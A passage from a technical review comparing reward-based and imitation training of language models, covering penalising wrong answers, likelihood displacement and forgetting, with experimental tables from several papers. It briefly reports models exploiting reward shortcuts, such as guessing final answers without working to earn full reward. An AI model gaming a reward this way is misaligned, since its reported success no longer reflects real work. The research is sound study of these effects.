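|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Penalise Double | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
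| Reward Halve | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Penalise Triple | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Penalising "Double" makes both correct words, "Halve" and "Add", more likely, whereas rewarding "Halve" makes "Add" less likely. Zhu and colleagues point to two further advantages of penalties. First, the factor 1 − π_y makes the update tiny for tokens the model is almost sure of, so penalising a wrong solution does little damage to the model's grammar. Second, negative-only training stops updating on a problem once the model no longer fails it.

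In the last row of the table, penalising the rare mistake "Triple" makes the common mistake "Double" more likely and both correct words less likely. Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Sampled Token*, use this "squeeze effect" to argue against Zhu and colleagues. They point out that when the penalised token is not the most likely one, the most likely token gains the most probability. *BAPO* (2025) similarly states that penalising likely tokens raises entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability, and that penalising unlikely tokens lowers it. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that negative feedback speeds up an irreversible collapse onto a few reasoning paths. That is too general, since penalising "Double" has the opposite effect. When Peng and colleagues tracked token probabilities during training, negative-only training still concentrated probability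 on the top token, but more slowly than positive-only training did.

### The two updates have the same average

The asymmetry between rewards and penalties also disappears on average if the samples are fresh and every response has equal weight. Training only on correct samples, with a reward of 1 for each, gives the REINFORCE update. Its average is ∇p, where p is the pass rate. Training only on wrong samples, with a penalty of 1 for each, gives an average update of −∇(1 − p), which is also ∇p. In the example, both methods change the four logits by −0.225, +0.165, +0.0825 and −0.0225 on average. Any difference between them must come from noise in individual updates or from departures from the conditions above, such as reusing samples or averaging the loss over a response's length.

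The noise could matter a great deal. Suppose the model always solves Betty's problem, half the time by halving and half the time by adding. The expected update is zero under either method. Negative-only training has no wrong answers to penalise, so it leaves the model unchanged. Positive-only training rewards whichever solution the model happens to sample. These updates cancel on average, but in a single run they form a random walk that can leave one solution with nearly all the probability. On a problem the model never solves, positive-only training does nothing, while negative-only training takes random steps away from the wrong answers it samples. Penalties should therefore preserve variety on problems the model usually solves and be least reliable on problems it usually fails.

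### Training on only one kind of answer

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training problems, sampling eight responses to each. One run used only the correct responses and another used only the wrong ones. Both used the model's own samples, so the comparison isn't affected by differences in where the responses came from.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
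|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, with correct answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Training only by penalising wrong answers produced nearly all of GRPO's gain in accuracy without any loss at 256 attempts. The model that learned only from correct answers did worse than the untrained model on MATH when given four or more attempts. Its entropy dropped quickly, while negative-only training kept entropy close to its starting level. The MATH results are stronger evidence than those on AIME, where the two models differ by only three problems at 256 attempts. Comparisons with GRPO are slightly uneven because GRPO had a KL penalty and the runs trained on only correct or only wrong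 answers did not.

A second experiment used Qwen3-4B, which can either write long reasoning before it answers or skip it. Before this training, it scored 94.5% on MATH at one attempt when it used the long reasoning. The researchers trained it with the long reasoning switched off. Negative-only training raised its score in that mode to 94.0% and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, but positive-only training did not improve it. The researchers conclude that rewarding correct samples strengthens whatever approach currently dominates, even if the model has a better one.

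Negative-only training became harmful after hundreds of updates. Weighted-REINFORCE, the variant in the last row of the table, did not have this problem. With fresh samples, changing the relative weights of correct and wrong answers doesn't alter the average direction of the update on a problem, so the small reward for correct answers probably helps by changing the noise in the updates.

Peng and colleagues repeated the comparison on six mathematics benchmarks. With the same Qwen model, average pass@256 was 80.3% for negative-only training, 76.1% for GRPO and 72.5% for positive-only training. With Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct, the figures were closer, at 69.7%, 69.5% and 67.8% in the same order. On logic puzzles that Qwen2.5-7B initially solved 3.1% of the time, Weighted-REINFORCE lowered accuracy to 0.8%, while positive-only training raised it to 27.3% and GRPO to 34.0%. This fits the expectation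 that penalties are least reliable when nearly every sample is wrong.

The paper's own method, CaSP, penalises a wrong token more heavily only when it is the model's top choice. It also shares the reward for a correct token among several likely alternatives. On the Qwen mathematics model, it scored higher than GRPO with one attempt (43.4% against 41.7%) and with 256 (80.5% against 76.1%). A more common way to keep variety is an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability more evenly. In a toy task with six successful sequences of actions, GRPO kept only one. GRPO with an entropy bonus kept all six but succeeded only 48% of the time, because the bonus also encouraged useless actions. CaSP kept all six and always succeeded.

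### Evidence that both kinds of answer are needed

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tried the same split on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They compared it with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that, among other changes, skips problems where all responses get the same reward.

| Model | Correct answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|
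| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improved, but less than with both | Improved, but less than with both |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Learned to guess answers without working | No steady progress, and some garbled text |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning got worse | Reasoning got worse |

On the DeepSeek model, negative-only training kept entropy higher and led to longer responses. It scored lower than positive-only training on the training problems but higher on AIME validation problems. The researchers conclude that wrong answers are key to generalisation. But accuracy declined under both methods, so this is evidence that negative-only training did less damage and doesn't show that it taught the model something more general.

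In the Qwen3-8B-Base results, positive-only training strengthened the shortcut of guessing the answer without working it out, which can earn the full reward. Negative-only training instead kept moving probability away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones appeared.

Tang and colleagues disagree with Zhu and colleagues about how far penalties alone can extend what a model can solve. Tang and colleagues found that negative-only training was only comparable to DAPO at 32 attempts on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model both groups used. They suggest that Zhu and colleagues' result holds only for certain models. Training settings may also matter. Tang and colleagues used different problems and made 16 updates per batch of samples, whereas Zhu and colleagues made four. Later updates on a batch use staler samples, which makes penalties riskier. DAPO may also be harder to beat than GRPO, because it is designed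 to preserve unlikely but correct tokens.

Tang and colleagues got their best validation results when correct answers had half the weight of wrong ones, compared with a tenth in Weighted-REINFORCE. *EAPO* (2026) likewise found that both correct and wrong answers were necessary for open-ended question answering. Changing the weight on wrong answers affected the reward much more there than changing the weight on correct ones.

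To see whether training produced new reasoning, Tang and colleagues counted short word sequences that had never appeared in the model's earlier responses. Negative-only training produced the most, DAPO fewer and positive-only training the fewest. But garbled text also contains new word sequences, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean the model has found new ways to solve problems.

### How penalties can fail

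Penalties are most dangerous when the samples come from another policy or an older copy of the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* analyses rewards of +1 and −1 on samples from a fixed policy μ. Without importance weights, *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* shows that the expected update maximises

Σ μ(y) log π(y) over correct responses − Σ μ(y) log π(y) over wrong responses.

The second sum can be improved without limit, because making a wrong response ten times less likely always improves the objective by the same amount, however unlikely the response already is. Training can therefore drive logits towards minus infinity and ruin the model's output. When training uses fresh samples, a response that has become very unlikely rarely appears again, so it is rarely penalised further. Stopping early, changing the baseline or adding a KL penalty can limit the damage, but according to the paper,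 these remedies work by partly or fully ignoring the wrong responses.

Correct responses can lose probability along with the wrong ones. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied this "likelihood displacement" in DPO, where the gap between the preferred and rejected responses can widen while both become less likely. In one experiment, they trained OLMo-1B to answer "No" rather than "Never" to a single prompt. On average over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability.

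The softmax calculation does not predict this because it assumes that training can change each logit separately. In a real network, a logit is the inner product of a vector for the token and a vector for the text so far, so changing the text's vector changes many logits together. Suppose words differ only in how negative they are, so that each word's vector is a single number: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 1.5 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" changes the text's vector by a multiple of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. If the multiple is 1, the logit of "Yes" rises by 0.5, that of "No" falls by 0.5 and that of "Never" falls by 0.75. Training raises "No" relative to "Never" as intended, but it also makes "Yes" more likely.

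In Razin and colleagues' theory, displacement is worse when the network represents the two responses similarly. When they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar responses from the training data prevented this fall, and worked better than adding an imitation term to the loss.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found a milder form of this effect in GRPO, even with fresh samples. For each problem, they started from the same model, made one update and measured how the probability of the sampled correct responses changed. On some problems it barely rose or even fell, and removing the penalties often made the gain several times larger. The wrong responses to these problems were often nearly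 correct, or had the right answer in the wrong format, so penalising them also penalised steps they shared with correct responses. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports the same effect in models that use search tools, and finds that low-probability wrong responses make it worse.

Still, Deng and colleagues found that dropping the penalties lowered average accuracy by 1.3%. Reducing the penalty only on the tokens where it most lowered the probability of correct responses worked better than plain GRPO. The pass rate also counts all correct responses, so it can rise even when the sampled ones become less likely, if others gain more probability than those lose.

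### When a check can only refute an answer

Sometimes a trainer can confidently identify only wrong answers. A program that fails a test is certainly faulty, but one that passes two tests may fail a third. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. On the programming benchmark CodeContests, the checker used in training ran an average of 1.9 tests per problem, compared with 12 in the full set. About 21% of the Qwen3-4B programs it accepted were wrong. On another benchmark, TACO, the figure was 64.5%.

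Their method, NOPO, penalises the rejected programs and never directly rewards the accepted ones. Two safeguards keep the penalties under control:

- The penalty on a response shrinks as the response becomes less likely than it was under the original model. At the researchers' settings, it halves after a fall of about 59,000-fold. For a response of 1,000 tokens, that requires each token to become only about 1% less likely.
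- The penalty is multiplied by the share of the 16 sampled programs that passed. If 4 passed, the weight is 0.25. If none passed, the model learns nothing from that problem, which prevents random steps away from one failure after another.

Negative-only training can still strengthen faulty programs that pass the visible tests, because penalising everything the checker rejects raises, on average, the total probability of everything it accepts. If p is the probability of passing the visible tests, NOPO's expected update at the start of training is proportional to p∇p, which has the same direction as GRPO's on each problem. The methods differ in how they weight problems, in their noise and in how strongly they limit later updates. These differences mattered on CodeContests, where the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose under GRPO but fell from 20.7% to 16.6% under NOPO.

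GRPO still scored much higher on CodeContests with one attempt per problem, at 37.2% against 26.9% for NOPO and 25.0% for the untrained model. With 512 attempts, NOPO scored 67.0%, the untrained model 51.1% and GRPO 48.5%. The GRPO and NOPO models were tested on the same problems they had trained on, although the final evaluation used the full set of tests.

Xu and colleagues therefore also tested the models on programming benchmarks not used in training. The table shows average pass@16 over three such benchmarks.

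| Training problems | No training | GRPO | Weighted-REINFORCE | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 23.7% | 23.3% | 27.7% | 29.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.9% | 24.9% | 30.9% | 31.9% |

The gains of the two methods that emphasise wrong answers transferred to the new benchmarks, but GRPO's did not. However, pass@16 scores rise with breadth as well as accuracy, and the researchers give no pass@1 results for these benchmarks, so NOPO may have transferred better skills or kept a wider variety of programs to try. GRPO was also trained on unreliable rewards, and a run with the full tests would show how much this reduced its performance. For methods dominated by penalties, the researchers used the last model saved before entropy went out of control, so the results don't show that such training is stable.

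### Breadth and accuracy on unfamiliar problems

Most of the evidence for penalties concerns the breadth of solutions. AIME 2025 problems are harder than most in MATH, and in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, positive-only training scored highest on them at one attempt (11.6%, against 10.0% for negative-only training). The difference is small, but it is no evidence that penalties made single answers more robust to harder problems.

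Peng and colleagues made a similar comparison using test tasks that differed more from the training tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on one set of logic puzzles and also tested it on BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. With one attempt, positive-only training scored 54.9% and GRPO 54.4%, both well above the untrained model's 42.4%. With 128 attempts, GRPO scored 86.8% and positive-only training 82.8%, but the untrained model reached 94.2%. Including wrong answers in training preserved some of the breadth that positive-only training lost on these unfamiliar tasks, but it did not improve accuracy with one attempt.

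Tang and colleagues provide some evidence that penalties can also improve single answers in other subjects. They trained three models on mathematics, then tested them on science questions and programming. Weighted-REINFORCE beat DAPO by 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points on science and by 0.7 to 1.4 on programming. However, for each method they reported the saved model with the best average score on the test benchmarks, so these small gains may not appear on new benchmarks.

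## The view that the model's own samples make the difference

With fresh samples and equal weights, rewarding correct answers moves a model in the same direction, on average, as penalising wrong ones. If reinforcement learning is still more robust than imitation, the reason may be that the model generates the responses itself and keeps generating new ones as it changes. In supervised fine-tuning, the responses usually come from a person or a stronger model. Several groups have tested this view by measuring catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a network learns a new task. Keeping old skills is only one kind of robustness, and only some of this evidence applies to spurious features.

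### Separating own samples from wrong answers

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They used each method to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and to train a robot-control model to pick up a can. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks covering general knowledge, programming and following instructions, and tested the robot on opening and closing drawers.

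A high learning rate can improve a new skill while weakening old ones, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. Reinforcement learning left the old scores nearly unchanged as accuracy on the new task rose, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply in mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning on the chemistry questions produced the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

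The mathematics demonstrations came from DeepSeek-R1 and the chemistry ones from GPT-4o, so the methods differed both in which model wrote the responses and in whether training used incorrect ones. To separate these factors, the researchers ran four methods on the chemistry questions.

| Source of responses | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
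| Other models, fixed in advance | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE uses rewards of 1 and 0. SimPO is a relative of DPO that needs no reference policy. Here it trained the model to prefer the correct demonstrations to wrong answers from an external model.

1–0 REINFORCE behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like supervised fine-tuning. GRPO and 1–0 REINFORCE train on the model's own samples, and at the same accuracy on chemistry they preserved more of the model's old skills. The baseline identity predicts that these two methods will be similar, so the SimPO result is more informative. It shows that learning from wrong answers does not prevent forgetting if another model wrote them. Setlur and colleagues, however, used fixed pairs containing the model's own mistakes, and none of the four methods trains on such pairs.

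### Distance from the original model

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the result by how far training moves the model. Let π₀ be the model before training and π the model afterwards. Their measure of distance is

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y | x) log[π₀(y | x)/π(y | x)], summed over responses y and averaged over problems x from the new task.

It is large when responses that used to be common have become rare. Computing it requires no data from the old tasks.

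The researchers built a toy task called ParityMNIST to study this distance in many fully trained networks. A small network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 6, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, much as a mathematics problem has many correct solutions. The researchers first trained the network on this task together with FashionMNIST, a clothing-recognition task. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured forgetting by the loss of accuracy on clothing.

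Reinforcement learning rewarded any answer with the same parity as the digit, so the network could keep giving the correct answers it already tended to give. The supervised labels were also correct, but they specified particular answers that were chosen arbitrarily. One set used 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, and another used 0 and 4 for even digits and 1 and 5 for odd ones.

The two sets of labels led to different trade-offs between learning and forgetting. But when the researchers plotted forgetting against the KL divergence KL(π₀ ‖ π), the results for all the methods fell on one curve. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), gave an R² of 0.93. Changes in the network's parameters predicted forgetting less well, with R² values of 0.34 to 0.58, as did changes in its internal activations, at 0.52 to 0.55.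 For the language models, the fit with KL(π₀ ‖ π) was looser (R² = 0.71), which the researchers attribute to noisy estimates.

A correlation could have other causes, so the researchers also chose labels to keep the distance small. For each image, they took the original network's probabilities for the correct digits and rescaled them to sum to 1. If the network gave 6 a probability of 0.4, 8 a probability of 0.2 and wrong digits the rest, the label was 6 two-thirds of the time and 8 one-third of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on these "oracle" labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another test, imitating the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning itself. In this toy task, the outputs the network learned mattered more than the learning rule.

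The oracle labels are also what a trainer would get by sampling from the original network and discarding the wrong answers. So the best method in the experiment was in effect rejection fine-tuning with as many samples as needed.

### The closest policy that is always right

The paper's theory starts from the same fact. Suppose the original policy's pass rate is p₀, and let π₀(· | correct) be that policy with the wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. For any policy q that gives only correct answers,

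KL(q ‖ π₀) = KL(q ‖ π₀(· | correct)) − log p₀.

The last term does not depend on q, and the first is zero only if q equals π₀(· | correct). This policy is therefore the closest to the original among all policies that are always correct.

Shenfeld and colleagues then state that policy gradients converge to the closest always-correct policy that the model can represent. Their theorem covers a single choice from a finite set of responses with a reward of 0 or 1. It has three further conditions:

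- The available policies form an exponential family with full support. A softmax with a separate logit for each response is an example.
- At least one of these policies is always correct.
- In each round, the new policy fits the current policy's correct samples exactly, or with errors that have a finite sum over all rounds.

Taken literally, the first two conditions conflict. Full support means every response, including the wrong ones, has nonzero probability, so no policy in the family is always correct. Allowing limits of such policies would resolve the conflict. The researchers also acknowledge that neural networks do not generally form an exponential family.

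The condition on fitting is a bigger problem, because policy-gradient methods take a small step towards the correct samples and then draw new ones. In the earlier example of a model choosing its next word, the correct words "Halve" and "Add" had probabilities of 0.30 and 0.15. The closest always-correct policy keeps this 2:1 ratio. The exact policy gradient changes each logit by π_v(R_v − p), so it raises the logit of "Halve" twice as fast as that of "Add". With very small steps, the odds of "Halve" over "Add" reach about 7:1 by the time the chance of a correct word is 0.95, and they keep growing without limit.

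The theorem therefore describes rejection fine-tuning with unlimited samples better than it describes GRPO. That fits the ParityMNIST results, in which the oracle labels beat reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can still stay much closer to the original model than imitating arbitrary labels does, but the proof does not show that it finds the closest solution.

### How fresh the samples have to be

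In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of reinforcement learning that prevents forgetting. They trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. After each training run, they tested the model on the other two tasks, on mathematics and on two safety benchmarks. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percentage points. A negative loss is a small improvement.

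| New task | Imitating a 70-billion-parameter model: gain, loss elsewhere | REINFORCE: gain, loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain, loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 25.2, 27.8 | 17.8, 7.7 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| Knowledge | 11.1, 38.5 | 8.6, −0.1 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Puzzles | 25.5, 36.4 | 7.5, −0.8 | 60.4, −0.5 |

REINFORCE, which does not use GRPO's advantage weights, also caused little forgetting, although it improved puzzle performance much less. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instructions. The researchers conclude that neither the advantage weights nor the KL penalty is the main protection against forgetting.

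Using the model's own samples did not prevent forgetting by itself. Chen and colleagues also tried one round of rejection fine-tuning, with five samples per problem from the original model. After this training on general knowledge, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct lost 34.6 points on the other tasks, compared with 0.3 after GRPO. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting caused by imitation, but the models learned less of the new task, even with more passes through the data.

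This seems to contradict the success of the oracle labels in ParityMNIST, which also reflect the original network's own correct answers. The results probably differ because of the number of possible answers. An image has only five correct labels, and the network trains on many similar images, so the labels can convey the whole distribution. But a written solution has a vast number of correct versions, and five samples include almost none of them. A model that fits those five closely makes the others less likely and can end up far from where it started, even though it generated all five.

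Refreshing the samples largely solved the problem. The researchers had two Qwen models generate new responses at the start of each pass through the problems, then fine-tuned each model on its own correct responses. On instruction-following and general-knowledge tasks, this repeated rejection fine-tuning was at least as accurate as imitating the larger model and caused little or no forgetting. Imitating the responses from a GRPO run also worked, with slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. Repeated rejection fine-tuning never directly penalises a wrong answer, and it needs new samples only once per pass instead of at every update.

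The paper gives an intuition based on the two directions of KL divergence. Let π* be the ideal policy. Supervised fine-tuning minimises KL(π* ‖ π), which is large if the model rarely produces outputs that the ideal policy does produce. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(π ‖ π*), which is large if the model produces outputs that the ideal policy rarely produces. Minimising the second divergence seems more likely to make a model lose old skills, because it penalises their loss less.

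In a simulation with a single bell curve as the policy, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more of the old task than imitation did. When the curve had moved far enough to cover 90% of the new task, its overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.70 under reinforcement learning and by 0.64 under imitation, on a scale from 0 to 1. With two bell curves, reinforcement learning could move one to the new task and leave the other almost where it was, while imitation reduced the old overlap by 0.12. However, reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new task was further from the policy's starting point. The simulation shows how a model's own samples could protect old skills, but language models are much more complex and may not behave the same way.

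Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned the arithmetic puzzles through GRPO, its divergence was 34.9 and it lost 0.9 points on other tasks. After one round of rejection fine-tuning on general knowledge, its divergence was 3.0, but it lost 14.0 points. Divergence may be useful for comparing methods on one task, but the same divergence can accompany very different amounts of forgetting on different tasks.

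Falling scores may also exaggerate how much a model has forgotten. After Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to imitate solutions to the puzzles, its win rate on a chat benchmark fell from 41.6% to 0.0%. A fall to zero suggests that the model had stopped writing ordinary replies, though it may still have known the answers. But the damage is probably not limited to format. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training, using a score that is 1 when the relations between paragraphs are unchanged. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

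### The case for selective updates

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, explain the same effect differently. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which processes images and text, on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. By the end, accuracy on each set had fallen from its best level by an average of 10.4 points with supervised fine-tuning and 2.3 with GRPO. On MMMU, a general benchmark, supervised fine-tuning lowered the score from 52.1% to 40.1%, while GRPO raised it to 54.2%.

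The researchers first tested two possible causes, the KL penalty and written reasoning. Removing the KL penalty barely changed the final average accuracy (59.5%, against 60.0% with it), although training became unstable on the last three tasks and needed restarts. Training without written reasoning gave 59.4%. They concluded that neither was the main protection.

Lai and colleagues attribute the effect to selective updates. GRPO does not change the model when all the responses to a problem get the same reward. Supervised fine-tuning always pushes the model towards the given answer, even if the model has already mastered the problem or is far from being able to solve it. According to Lai and colleagues, these extra changes can damage the model's existing knowledge.

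Shenfeld and colleagues wrote that the 2025 preprint's explanation was learning from negative examples, while Chen and colleagues wrote that it was implicit regularisation from the advantage estimate. The June 2026 version credits selective updates and does not single out negative examples. It describes this explanation as empirically motivated, not formally proven.

The results for 1–0 REINFORCE show that a model can avoid forgetting without skipping these problems. If all the samples are correct, 1–0 REINFORCE still updates the model on every one of them. But if the model always solves a problem, these updates cancel on average, and if it never solves one, there are no correct samples to learn from. Fresh sampling therefore makes the average update selective even without GRPO's comparison within a group, so the explanation based on selective updates and the one based on the model's own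 samples may largely be the same.

The paper gives limited direct evidence for its mechanism. The researchers compared training on easy and hard problems but did not measure how updates on one task interfered with another. When they removed the problems that the model could not solve at the start, forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. If those problems contributed nothing, one would not expect removing them to increase forgetting, although some may have become solvable during training.

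The comparison is also uneven, because supervised fine-tuning had a learning rate ten times as high as GRPO's. It learned one task much better, scoring 62.2% on questions about pathology images, compared with 41.3% for GRPO. GRPO may have appeared more stable partly because it changed the model less. This is less likely to explain Shenfeld and colleagues' results, because their experiments covered a wide range of settings.

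### How copying a style can cause mistakes

A correct answer to 2 + 2 could be "4", "four" or "The answer is 4", and a teacher may prefer one of these. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves that copying such a preference can be enough to make a model forget, even if every demonstration is correct.

In their setup, a problem is a list of numbers, x, and the answer belongs to one of two classes, such as yes or no. Each class has M equally correct wordings. The model scores each wording a as w_a · x, turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, and outputs the wording with the highest score. The rule for choosing the right class is the same in every task, but tasks differ in the other features of their typical problems and in which wordings the teacher prefers.

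With a step size of η, the change in w_a after one problem is

- η(1 − π_a)x for the teacher's wording and −ηπ_a x for every other wording, with supervised fine-tuning, and
- ηπ_a(R_a − p)x for every wording, with the exact policy gradient.

Here, R_a is 1 if the wording belongs to the right class and 0 otherwise, and p is the total probability of that class. The policy gradient is the same for two wordings that have the same meaning and the same probability. If wordings with the same meaning start out equally likely, they therefore stay equally likely. Supervised fine-tuning favours whichever wording the teacher used.

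Averaged over the wordings in a class, the policy-gradient update is exactly p times the supervised update, so both methods push the model toward the same meanings. The difference in how much the model forgets comes from their effects on style.

Suppose the teacher writes "yes" for 99% of positive answers and "yeah" for the rest, but uses "no" and "nope" equally often. Suppose also that every problem in the new task has a long, irrelevant introduction. In the first supervised updates, the introduction changes each wording's score in proportion to the wording's share of the teacher's answers within its class minus 1/M. This difference is 0.99 − 0.5 = +0.49 for "yes" and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for both "no" and "nope". When a problem gives only weak evidence for a negative answer, the teacher's preference for "yes" over "yeah" can therefore lead the model to answer "yes" incorrectly.

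The theorem assumes that the model starts with perfect accuracy on the old task and no preference among wordings. It also assumes that the new task's problems share some feature on average, that the teacher's strongest preference is stronger in one class than in the other, and that each update averages over all possible problems. Under these conditions, supervised fine-tuning makes mistakes on both tasks for at least a limited period, while the exact policy gradient makes none.

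In a numerical example with such a 99% preference, the error rate on the old task rose from zero to 13.4%, then fell to 1.25% after much longer training. Liang and colleagues proved that with small enough steps the error rate eventually returns to zero, because the model's evidence about meaning outgrows the effect of style. When they removed either the teacher's preferences or the features shared by a task's problems, the gap between the methods in these averaged updates disappeared.

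Practical reinforcement learning estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses, and each correct sample makes its own wording more likely relative to the other correct wordings. If the model starts with no preference among them, these changes average to zero, but any single change creates a preference. Averaging K samples divides the variance of this noise by K. Once a preference exists, the factor π_a in the policy gradient gives the more common wording a larger push, as it did with "Halve" and "Add". In simulations, results with sampled responses moved closer to those of the exact gradient as K rose from 1 to 1,024. With only 25 training problems per task, reinforcement learning also made mistakes, though fewer than supervised fine-tuning at every learning rate tested.

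The theorem assumes a symmetric start, which is unrealistic because a pretrained language model already strongly favors some wordings over others. The result shows that reinforcement learning can avoid picking up a new stylistic bias from a teacher, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning removes the biases a model already has.

### Old skills and old habits

Tests for forgetting measure whether a model can still do unrelated tasks. They don't measure whether it relies on spurious features to solve the new task, which requires a separate test. Staying close to the original model helps prevent forgetting, but it can make reliance on spurious features worse because it preserves bad habits along with useful skills.

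At one step of Betty's problem, the model needlessly doubles the price in 10% of its samples. The always-correct policy closest to the original model keeps correct solutions in their original proportions, including those that double the price and recover, so it still doubles the price about 6.5% of the time. This policy is ideal by a measure of forgetting. Exponential advantage weighting with β = 0.1 lowers the rate to 0.4%, but only by moving further from the original model at that step.

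Training on its own samples still protects a model from acquiring another model's habits. Students that imitated DeepSeek-R1 picked up its tendency to keep branching into new ideas. A student that trains on its own samples will rarely produce such a pattern unless it already had it, so training has little to reinforce. This does not protect against a reward-predictive shortcut that the model already uses. If halving the price always earns full reward in training, the closest always-correct policy may halve the price more often.

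Training on the model's own samples also explains only part of the result that Setlur and colleagues reported. It could explain why imitating the model's own solutions worked as well as imitating solutions by GPT-4 and Gemini to twice as many problems. It cannot by itself explain why training on pairs was four times as data-efficient as rejection fine-tuning, because both methods used the model's own solutions. The two methods also differed in the number and selection of samples.

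### When checking is easier than generating

Fresh samples may also help a model learn the new task itself. This is puzzling at first, because a model's own samples contain no outside information, so anything new has to come from the reward. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a 2025 paper by Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, studies this puzzle in learning from human preferences. A trainer can use pairs of preferred and rejected responses directly, as DPO does, or fit a reward model to the same pairs and use it to score fresh samples. The paper proves that, under idealised assumptions, both methods produce equally good policies if the reward models and the policies are equally expressive. In its experiments on summarising text, however, training on fresh samples worked better.

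The best-supported explanation was that judging a summary is often simpler than writing one, and a simple judge is easier to learn from limited data. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that some simple judge would rate highest, while direct training has to search all possible policies. When the researchers limited summaries to two words, which made writing them about as simple as judging them, training on fresh samples lost its advantage.

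Checking a solution is easier than generating one, especially for math problems with known answers. Comparing Betty's answer with 5 takes one line of code, and the same line can score any solution the model generates, including kinds that no demonstration contains.

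## The view that training data explains the gap

Experiments that compare imitation with reinforcement learning usually change the training data as well as the learning rule. The imitator often gets one solution per problem from another model, while the reinforcement learner makes many attempts of its own and learns only from problems it can sometimes solve. Some researchers think these differences in data, together with short training runs, account for much of imitation's apparent weakness. They mainly dispute two findings, one about tasks whose rules change and one about transfer from mathematics to other subjects.

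### A card game with new rules

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that processes images and text, on two tasks. In a card game, the model sees four playing cards and has to write an equation that uses each number once and equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The prompt always states the current rule. In the other task, the model follows written directions through real streets. It trains with compass commands such as "north", but in the test it has to use commands such as "left" and "slightly right".

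The researchers first fine-tuned the model briefly so that it answered in the required format. Without this stage, reinforcement learning on the card game failed completely. From the same starting point, they then used either more supervised fine-tuning on expert answers or reinforcement learning, with equal amounts of computation. The table shows the share of card problems solved and the share of navigation moves that were correct under the new rules.

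| Test under a new rule | Starting point | More supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

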